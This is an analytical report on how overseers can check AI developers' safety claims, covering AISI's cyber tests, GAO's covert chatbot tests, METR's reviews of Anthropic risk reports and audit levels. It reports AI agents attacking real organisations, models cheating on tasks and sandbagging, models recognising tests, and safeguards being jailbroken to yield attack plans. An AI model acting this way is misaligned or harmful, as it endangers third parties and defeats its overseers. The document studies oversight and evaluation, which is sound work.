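Seven of the rows concern Anthropic, which searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer that searched less thoroughly or published less would have fewer rows, so the count isn't evidence that Anthropic's documents are less accurate than other companies'. The cases also aren't independent of one another, because Anthropic might not have searched in July if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident. Like the cases from other industries, these can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they can help an overseer decide where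 to look first.

Only two capability claims appear here, and it would be especially risky to take that as a reason to trust such claims. When a test underestimates what a model can do, nothing visible happens until somebody uses the ability, and few people outside the companies have had enough access to find out sooner.

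## What can outside tests of a model confirm?

Outsiders can check capability claims more directly than other claims, by giving the model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. The most important 2026 example concerns hacking. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September and gave its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same rating in November. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for both models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

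### The steps of a test

1. The tester chooses a claim and decides what would count for or against it. OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. The other is that, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.
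2. The tester gets access to a version of the model. AISI had four days in November with a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, and ran it without the cyber safeguards, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports.
3. The tester tries to bring out everything the model can do (elicitation). This means choosing the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and how much computing power each attempt may use.
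4. The tester scores the result. It is easier to tell whether a model has taken over a network than whether it has written a good plan, but the tester still has to check for cheating. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.
5. The tester compares the result with the developer's figure. This only works if the conditions match. For example, OpenAI published a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks from known flaws. That score came from the permissive access it gives to approved security users. Someone with an ordinary account might well get a lower score without either side having made a mistake.

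### What the Zero Energy result supports

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier practice networks, Zero Energy didn't include a weak route for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way through.

| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
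|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April. No human helped the models. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

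AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, specifically the condition about complete attacks. I think that is right, and the support is unusually independent. AISI has no product to advertise, and the network was new, so its details are unlikely to have leaked into the models' training data. OpenAI worried about such leaks with ExploitBench, and built a second version from 20 recently disclosed flaws.

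Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out some limits of the test. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker who was already inside the network would. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a well-defended network from the inside than that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

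The test network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. So the test can't show whether either model could avoid detection. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention live defenders, so this limit matters more to a company worried about being attacked than to an overseer checking the rating.

The evidence on OpenAI's other condition, about flaws in many real systems, is more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, the company that built the environment in Anthropic's incidents. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the "Easy" challenges, 30% of the "Medium" and 39% of the "Hard", compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Both models did better on "Hard" than on "Medium", so the labels don't track difficulty very well, and the zero on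 "Elite" is hard to interpret.

OpenAI told the public that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". AISI's result comes from one network, so it supports the rating better than it supports that claim.

### What each kind of access can reach

| Access | What it allows | Claims it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The normal interface | Using the product as a customer does | Safeguard claims, and a minimum for capability claims | A refusal may hide an ability |
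| Safeguards off | Asking directly for dangerous work | Capability claims | The developer decides who gets it and for which version |
| Reasoning visible | Reading the steps the model writes before it acts | Claims about why a model acts as it does, and whether it suspects a test | The written reasoning may not be the real cause |
| The model's internals | Training the model further, or examining its computations | Capability claims about a model that may be holding back, and claims about hidden aims | Few outsiders get it, and the methods are immature |

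An overseer can't use a test of a model's skill to judge its safeguards, or the reverse. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's cyber team, states that its results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use. AISI's twelve successes are therefore no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards fail. Equally, if the public version refuses a task, that is no evidence that the model lacks the skill to do it.

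When a developer lets anyone download a model, outsiders can examine its internals without permission and can be sure they have the released version. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For the strongest models, though, testers still need the developer's cooperation for any access beyond the normal interface.

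### GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

One large advantage of the normal interface is that a tester can use it without telling the developer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, did this in spring 2026. It chose the four most used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) based on usage statistics. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) notes that GAO randomly assigned the platforms to the scenarios.

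According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four platforms produced a feasible attack plan in under 12 hours. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals or account suspensions, but common techniques got around them. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the plans were viable. The information wasn't new, but the platforms compiled it within hours, and GAO would have expected that to take weeks or months.

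This is evidence against any claim that the safeguards on these products reliably stop a determined user from planning an attack. It is good evidence because GAO tested what the public could use, much as the researchers in West Virginia tested ordinary Volkswagens, and the companies had no chance to prepare. All four platforms failed, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

GAO's tests don't refute every safeguard claim the companies have made. For example, Anthropic's statement that it had found no "critical severity" jailbreak concerned Fable 5.1, which came out after the tests. GAO also gave each platform only one of the two scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank the four. Because the information was already available, an overseer would need to compare people using the chatbots with people using an ordinary search engine to learn how much the chatbots add to the danger.

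### When an outside test contradicts the developer

OpenAI's and AISI's findings conflict more directly on how GPT-6 Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI praised the model at launch for "respecting task boundaries". This was consistent with OpenAI's finding that Astra was less prone to harmful actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people's systems depend on.

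Both could be true, because OpenAI and AISI used different scenarios, and a model might break fewer rules overall while breaking this one more often. It might also attempt more attacks of this kind because it is better at spotting the opportunity. To resolve the contradiction, someone would have to run Astra and Sol on both sets of scenarios. Until then, an overseer shouldn't accept OpenAI's claim as a general one.

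### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, giving each company skilled outside testers. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models tested as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards for the tests. According to VentureBeat, both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

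A rival developer has skills that many outside testers lack, and no commercial reason to be lenient. But when two companies are about to publish results on each other, both have a reason to be polite, and both benefit if the industry looks responsible. The models were also already public, so the exchange couldn't inform a decision to release them.

Newer models have since replaced all six. Government institutes and specialist firms have done much of the outside testing relevant to the largest claims. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and it has tested some other models jointly with its American counterpart. It also expects to run other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would let overseers compare models on the same task without relying on two competitors for the comparison.

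### Why a failure to find danger is weaker evidence

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and a hurried test would reveal it 60% of the time. Suppose also that a model without the ability would appear to have it 2% of the time, through cheating or a scoring error. The likelihood ratios are:

- 0.60 ÷ 0.02 = 30 if the model succeeds
- 0.40 ÷ 0.98 = 0.41 if it fails

An overseer who starts at 50% would be 97% confident that the model has the ability after a success, but would still see a 29% chance of it after a failure. If the test were thorough enough to reveal the ability 95% of the time when the model has it, a failure would lower that chance to about 5%. The value of a reassuring result therefore depends almost entirely on how hard the tester tried to bring out the ability and whether the model performed as well as it could.

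The best documented problem is that tests may not draw out a model's full abilities. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least six of the eleven as failures, and the model would have looked much less dangerous. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. Sol's failure doesn't show that it is harmless, since it powered about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Even for the two models that succeeded, AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

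Short testing windows make outside tests more likely to miss an attack because they limit the number of attempts. If an attack works 5% of the time, ten runs will miss it about 60% of the time. Someone who makes a hundred runs will almost certainly succeed at least once. A criminal with months to work may therefore find an attack that a careful evaluator missed in four days.

A model may also recognise the test. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated test system). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running the sandbox and inferred the identity of one of the human operators. That doesn't show that the agent would have behaved differently, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often recognition changes a result. But a model that knows it is being tested can pretend to be weaker than it is (sandbagging).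 Because it can't appear stronger than it is without cheating, recognition mostly undermines reassuring findings of low capability.

A model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. The models in Anthropic's incidents attacked real systems while reasoning that they were in a simulation. A model that misbehaves in an obvious test might therefore behave better when it believes the stakes are real, although an overseer would be unwise to rely on that.

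Finally, the tested version may differ from the released one. In April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an older and weaker practice network, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts this could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But in 3 of 10 attempts the later version also completed an industrial control network that no earlier model had beaten. An overseer relying on the first test would have had outdated information about a model with the same name.

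Safeguards can change even faster than models. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test that configuration. Blocking the known jailbreaks is worthwhile, but experts might still have found a new one with another six hours of work.

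### Claims that tests barely reach

Tests show what a model does, so they can't confirm the many statements in a safety document about what people did. An outsider could rerun the tests in Anthropic's September card on the released model and get the same scores, but that wouldn't prove that Anthropic had tested the final version, because a slightly earlier snapshot might have scored the same. Ranbaxy's tablets posed the same problem. No experiment on Astra can show whether anyone at OpenAI considered its loss-of-control tier before launch.

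An outside tester can refute a claim that a system card is complete by finding a serious problem that the card omits. Finding nothing new doesn't confirm the claim, because the tester may have missed a problem.

AISI discovered a problem of this kind by accident in July 2026, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of the models involved, and Anthropic's earlier system cards had described only milder behaviour of this sort. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving its GPT-5.6 Sol. The two counts can both be right, because AISI counted runs and one run can contain several events.

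Outside tests are weakest at confirming what happens inside a company. While Anthropic's biological-weapon filters were off for contractors, a tester using the public version of Claude would have found them running normally. Companies also keep some models internal, such as the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Even the investigators OpenAI invited in could not run that prototype.

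A developer can narrow this gap by letting outsiders test its internal controls. AISI has attacked the internal monitors of several leading AI companies to find their weak points. Such a test can measure how often a monitor catches violations the testers planted. It can't establish whether the company runs the monitor on all its traffic or how staff respond to its alerts, because that evidence is in the company's own records.

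## What can reviewers with confidential access confirm?

Developers sometimes invite outsiders to see their records. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports this way since 2025. It breaks the company's argument into claims, asks for the evidence behind them and publishes a judgement on each.

For each major claim, METR judges separately whether Anthropic supplied enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees. It can therefore agree with a claim and still find the argument for it poor. It calls a flaw "critical" only if the flaw would make METR disagree significantly with the main conclusion.

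### October 2025: a checklist and one interview

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own unwanted actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's capabilities. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

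METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or reject. They included these:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Anthropic had not kept back anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

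With the checklist, a company that is withholding such information can't confirm the third assumption without making a false statement. METR also asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers, so anyone who knew an answer was wrong would have a chance to object.

METR could not publish the answers. It tried to check them by interviewing Anthropic employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though an interview with one volunteer gives limited reassurance.

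A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An outsider with only the finished model would have found this very hard to discover, and Anthropic itself apparently hadn't known.

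METR also had to rely on claims it could not verify, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR considered those estimates material to its judgement of what Opus 4 could do. It acknowledged that it had taken many claims on good faith, and that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

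METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful goals, or recognise that it was being tested, without writing anything about it. METR and Anthropic exchanged several drafts between August and October. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9.

### March 2026: objections that METR withdrew in private

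METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* made a similar check on Claude Opus 4.6 in about three weeks. Anthropic shared five passages it had redacted from the public version, another internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A reviewer who has both the redacted and unredacted versions of a text can check the redactions directly. METR found that Anthropic had labelled one redacted passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive, and that the company could have published part of another. METR still thought that none of the five redacted passages would have told the public much more about the risk.

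METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Such behaviour was one reason METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

Through private correspondence with Anthropic, METR learned of two problems that readers of the risk report would not have known about. An automatic scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and Anthropic then had people do a basic check of those. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse at this than reported, which made it look slightly safer. But the faults also made METR slightly more inclined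 to expect undiscovered ones in Anthropic's other experiments.

In a few places METR dropped or softened an objection because of something Anthropic told it, and marked the item "resolved by private correspondence". Sometimes it could describe what it had learned only in general terms. To accept these changes, readers have to trust METR's judgment.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said its confidence was based partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

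### May 2026: a survey of sixteen employees

METR's next review covered a different section of Anthropic's argument about the same model. In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that there was a "very low" risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer hard enough to settle the question, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

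The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The survey and its follow-up went like this:

1. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
2. The other five gave higher answers. Three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible.
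3. Anthropic sent direct messages to those five, and only those five, to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
4. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

The last step was wrong because one of the five had never directly answered the question, which Anthropic disclosed when METR asked for more detail. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

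METR had repeated part of this mistake two months earlier, in March. It criticised the follow-up because it may have pressured people, but it also wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. METR then had Anthropic's account of the survey and had not yet learned about the fifth person. A reviewer who works from a summary tends to repeat its errors, which then gain the authority of an independent organisation.

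A worse problem than the missing answer was that the survey's lowest option covered everything from 0% to just under 50%. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague, they would have ticked the same box as if they had thought the chance was one in a thousand. The survey therefore gave very little support to "very low".

METR had several other objections:

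- The survey opened by telling employees that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both might have nudged people towards lower answers.
- Following up only with those who gave alarming answers could move the result in one direction but not the other. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.
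- METR's own randomised trials had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.
- Anthropic considered only full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people merely chose the direction, research could still speed up enormously.
- Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

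METR accepted the original risk report's conclusion because it had other evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. METR had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately supplied further material, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not enough by itself.

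METR published two versions of this review. The original treats the miscounted answer as a significant issue, while the updated one assumes Anthropic will correct the text. METR recommends the original, which describes the document readers had. Overseers should want both, because they can't tell from a review of the corrected text alone how much needed correcting.

### Why weak support matters when the conclusion is true

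Since METR agreed with Anthropic in the end, the survey probably did no harm if the only decision was about Opus 4.6. But an overseer also has to decide how far to trust the next risk report, and the same method may give "very low" for a dangerous model.

Most of the evidence that the February conclusion depended on would also be missing when an overseer needed it most. Months of uneventful public use come only after a release, so they can't help anyone decide whether to allow it. A model used only inside a company never builds up that record, and the risk from automated AI research arises largely inside the company. In those cases, the developer's own argument may be nearly all an overseer has.

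Similarly, in a financial audit, if a company records €10 million in a bank account without checking, and the money is there, its accounts are correct. Anyone who judged the company only by whether its figures were right would then trust it more, despite its bad controls.

The models soon came closer to the threshold. A blog post on the later document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its "low" risk rating for automated research because its best tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A survey option of "below 50%" is even less useful when models are this close to the threshold.

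### What METR could check each time

Later reviewers did not always have more access than earlier ones. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report for their October 2026 review of the misalignment section, and they describe their work as "relatively lightweight".

| Review | What Anthropic shared | What METR could check itself | What it took largely on trust |
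|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, sample data, checklist answers, one interview | Redactions, reasoning, one employee's view of the answers | Computation estimates, most checklist answers |
| March 2026 | Redacted passages, internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Redactions, reasoning, the model's behaviour on METR's own tasks | Results of internal scans and experiments |
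| May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of the follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | The survey's design, reasoning, the model's abilities on METR's own tasks | What employees said in the follow-ups |
| October 2026 | The internal report only | Reasoning | The facts in the report |

METR could assess the reasoning every time, and found faults in it even when it could not check the facts. Assessing the reasoning helps with overall-risk claims but less with a claim such as "we found no incidents", which can be false however well the company argues. But reading an internal report does show whether the public version leaves out something worse. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the public version of the August document is reassuring only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

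### How the terms of engagement bias results

Anthropic could veto the March, May and October 2026 reviews, and it checked them for confidential information before publication. It vetoed none of them, and the changes it obtained were small. In March, for instance, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

A veto can matter even when it isn't used, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that a reviewer criticises 80% of badly supported claims and 10% of well-supported ones. A favourable review is then 4.5 times as likely for a well-supported claim as for a badly supported one (0.90 ÷ 0.20). That ratio stays the same if the developer vetoes half of the critical reviews, because it vetoes no favourable ones. But an overseer who counts published reviews will see too few critical ones.

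A veto does less harm if the public knows that a review is under way. In the same example, a review that starts but never appears is eight times as likely when the claim is badly supported as when it is well supported (0.40 ÷ 0.05), so a missing review is a warning sign. METR had Anthropic's permission to say publicly that it was working on the March and May reviews, so people could have noticed if a veto had kept either one from being published.

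A reviewer does more damage by softening its own criticism. If it makes a quarter of its critical reviews read as favourable, perhaps hoping for another invitation, the ratio for a favourable review falls from 4.5 to about 2.3, because readers can't tell which reviews were softened.

METR has been unusually open about this second problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. The other terms were softer:

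- A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.
- Companies could redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some supporting details without any note.
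- METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim if the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR says its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Leaving out claims that are hard to defend is ordinary good practice, and a reviewer with no stake in those relationships might have cut some of the same sentences. But that reviewer would have applied the same standard to claims that flatter the companies, and METR doesn't describe doing that.

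All four terms make it harder to publish negative findings, so an overseer can give more weight to those that were published. METR still published its conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. Readers can infer much less from the absence of a complaint about any one company, and an insurer choosing between the four companies would learn almost nothing.

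### What changed in October 2026

Since at least the spring, METR had wanted to let companies make redactions but not exercise general vetoes. On 14 October 2026, it published a statement of its approach to risk assessment, under which it can disclose whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted material.

A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish its safety findings without a company veto. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise in how tests go wrong and independence, which rules out owning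 shares in the company.

An employee can notice things that nobody thought to put in a file. In the case of the May review, an evaluator inside the company might have read the five follow-up exchanges and immediately noticed that the answer was missing. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions.

The new terms leave Anthropic in control of confidential evidence. In its November assessment of AI research at the company, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers now know how much is missing, which they couldn't learn from the Frontier Risk Report, but they still can't check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions.

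Funding is also unsettled. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic too. Each firm expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work. Anthropic conceded that no standards exist yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more accurately under a package of changes that included payment from a central pool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation for safety whoever pays for the evaluation.

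### Four levels of assurance

These reviews are all called "independent", although one relied on a single document and another on months of questions. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell them apart. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to assume.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Can the auditor rule out significant deception by the company? | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
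|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | No | A baseline for advanced AI in general |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | No | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | No | Research and early trials, since it is not yet feasible |
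| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Yes | Research and later trials, since it is not yet feasible |

Audits at the first three levels therefore depend on the developer's honesty, though less so at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor can find a badly designed survey or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, and can prompt an honest company to correct itself, as METR did over the training pressure in 2025. This auditor would probably miss a log that the company had withheld. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to notice the omission, for example by comparing governance records with staff interviews, but a company that prepared both carefully could still hide it.

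Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of January 2026 at AAL-1, so METR's reviews up to then reached that level at most. The employee-like access announced in October seems closer to AAL-2. But AAL-2 covers the whole company, so a review of one section of a risk report would still fall short of it, however much the reviewers could see.

An accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models or software. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. They propose combining periodic deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. METR did part of this in its March review when it examined which conditions would have to hold for Anthropic's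 conclusion to cover later models. METR wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards.

Several people who wrote the proposal, including three from METR, work for organisations that carry out or promote such audits. They have rare expertise and would also benefit if governments adopted the scheme.

### Abstraction errors

Deep access doesn't help if the reviewer looks at the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone reaches a wrong conclusion by judging the whole from a part or a simplified version. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so a rigorous test of one piece can mislead reviewers about the rest.

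Suppose Anthropic had invited a reviewer in early 2026 to examine its biological-weapon classifiers. The reviewer could have read the code, run thousands of dangerous prompts and correctly reported that the classifiers worked. But the reviewer would have been wrong to conclude that nobody outside Anthropic could get help with biological weapons from its models, because the classifiers were off for contractors. To find this out, someone would have had to ask where the company ran its models, because more access to the classifiers would not have revealed it.

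The same error can arise in other ways. A reviewer who studies only released models will miss internal ones, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A reviewer who reads a monitoring policy may assume that staff act on every alert. Anthropic made a similar simplification when it used AI research to represent all research, which may well be sound, but it needed to give an argument for doing so.

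For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the organisation as a whole. That costs far more than reviewing a document, and few auditors have all the expertise it requires. METR, for example, did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early indicator for the other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors to fill such gaps.

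### Should the developer arrange the review?

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a case for reviews that developers arrange themselves. According to the paper, outsiders can confirm the developer's own work, test its claims by different methods, or supply skills and staff that it lacks. In this account, the developer chooses when and how deeply to involve them, and their assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best.

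A reviewer whom the company trusts can comment while a test is still easy to change. Staff are probably more willing to admit doubts to a colleague than to an inspector. A company also has to organize its records before sharing them, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that doing so for METR turned up the fourth incident.

When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an assurance checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) notes that the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. For instance, METR needed to know how far it could rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI was the obvious source. But the answers were OpenAI's statements, so they strengthened METR's tests only to the extent that OpenAI was honest and well informed.

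To limit the developer's control over a review, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria as well as checking the methods a company has already picked. They would also require a waiting period for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor. Companies could still correct factual errors before publication but could not influence the conclusions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that doubts about the evaluators' independence persist even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with them.

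The two sides disagree mainly about how developers would respond to stricter terms. If developers shared less, an overseer could end up with a reviewer who is more independent but knows less. The experience so far is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team's findings at the same time as it widened the team's access. But Anthropic did so voluntarily and kept the right to redact, and its choice doesn't show what other companies would accept.

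Stricter independence would also not solve a problem that Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, considers more basic. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. In the February survey, for example, the lowest possible answer was "below 50%", and that would still have been true if a government inspector had put the same question to the same sixteen people.

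## What can public records and outside witnesses confirm?

A developer cannot redact a court file, an air permit or an aerial photograph the way it can redact what an invited reviewer publishes. Courts and regulators also make most of their records for reasons unrelated to AI safety, so they have little motive to make a safety document look right or wrong. However, these records seldom address the exact claim an overseer is worried about.

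### Who makes each record, and what a falsehood costs

The penalties in this table are those of American law.

| Source | Who creates it | Claims it can test | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | The parties and their lawyers | Procedure and internal claims | Perjury charges for sworn statements, and sanctions for lawyers who allege facts without a basis |
| Securities filings | The company, with its executives' signatures | Internal and overall-risk claims that matter to investors | Investor lawsuits and fines, and prison for deliberate fraud |
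| Permits | The company applies and a regulator decides | Internal claims about sites and equipment | Fines or prosecution for knowingly false applications |
| Satellite and thermal images | Satellite operators, campaigners, journalists | Internal claims about sites and equipment | No specific penalty, though a false accusation can lead to a libel suit |
| Archived versions and change logs | Web archives, or the developer itself | Procedure claims about which rule applied when | Usually none, unless a developer's misstatement breaks consumer-protection or AI law |
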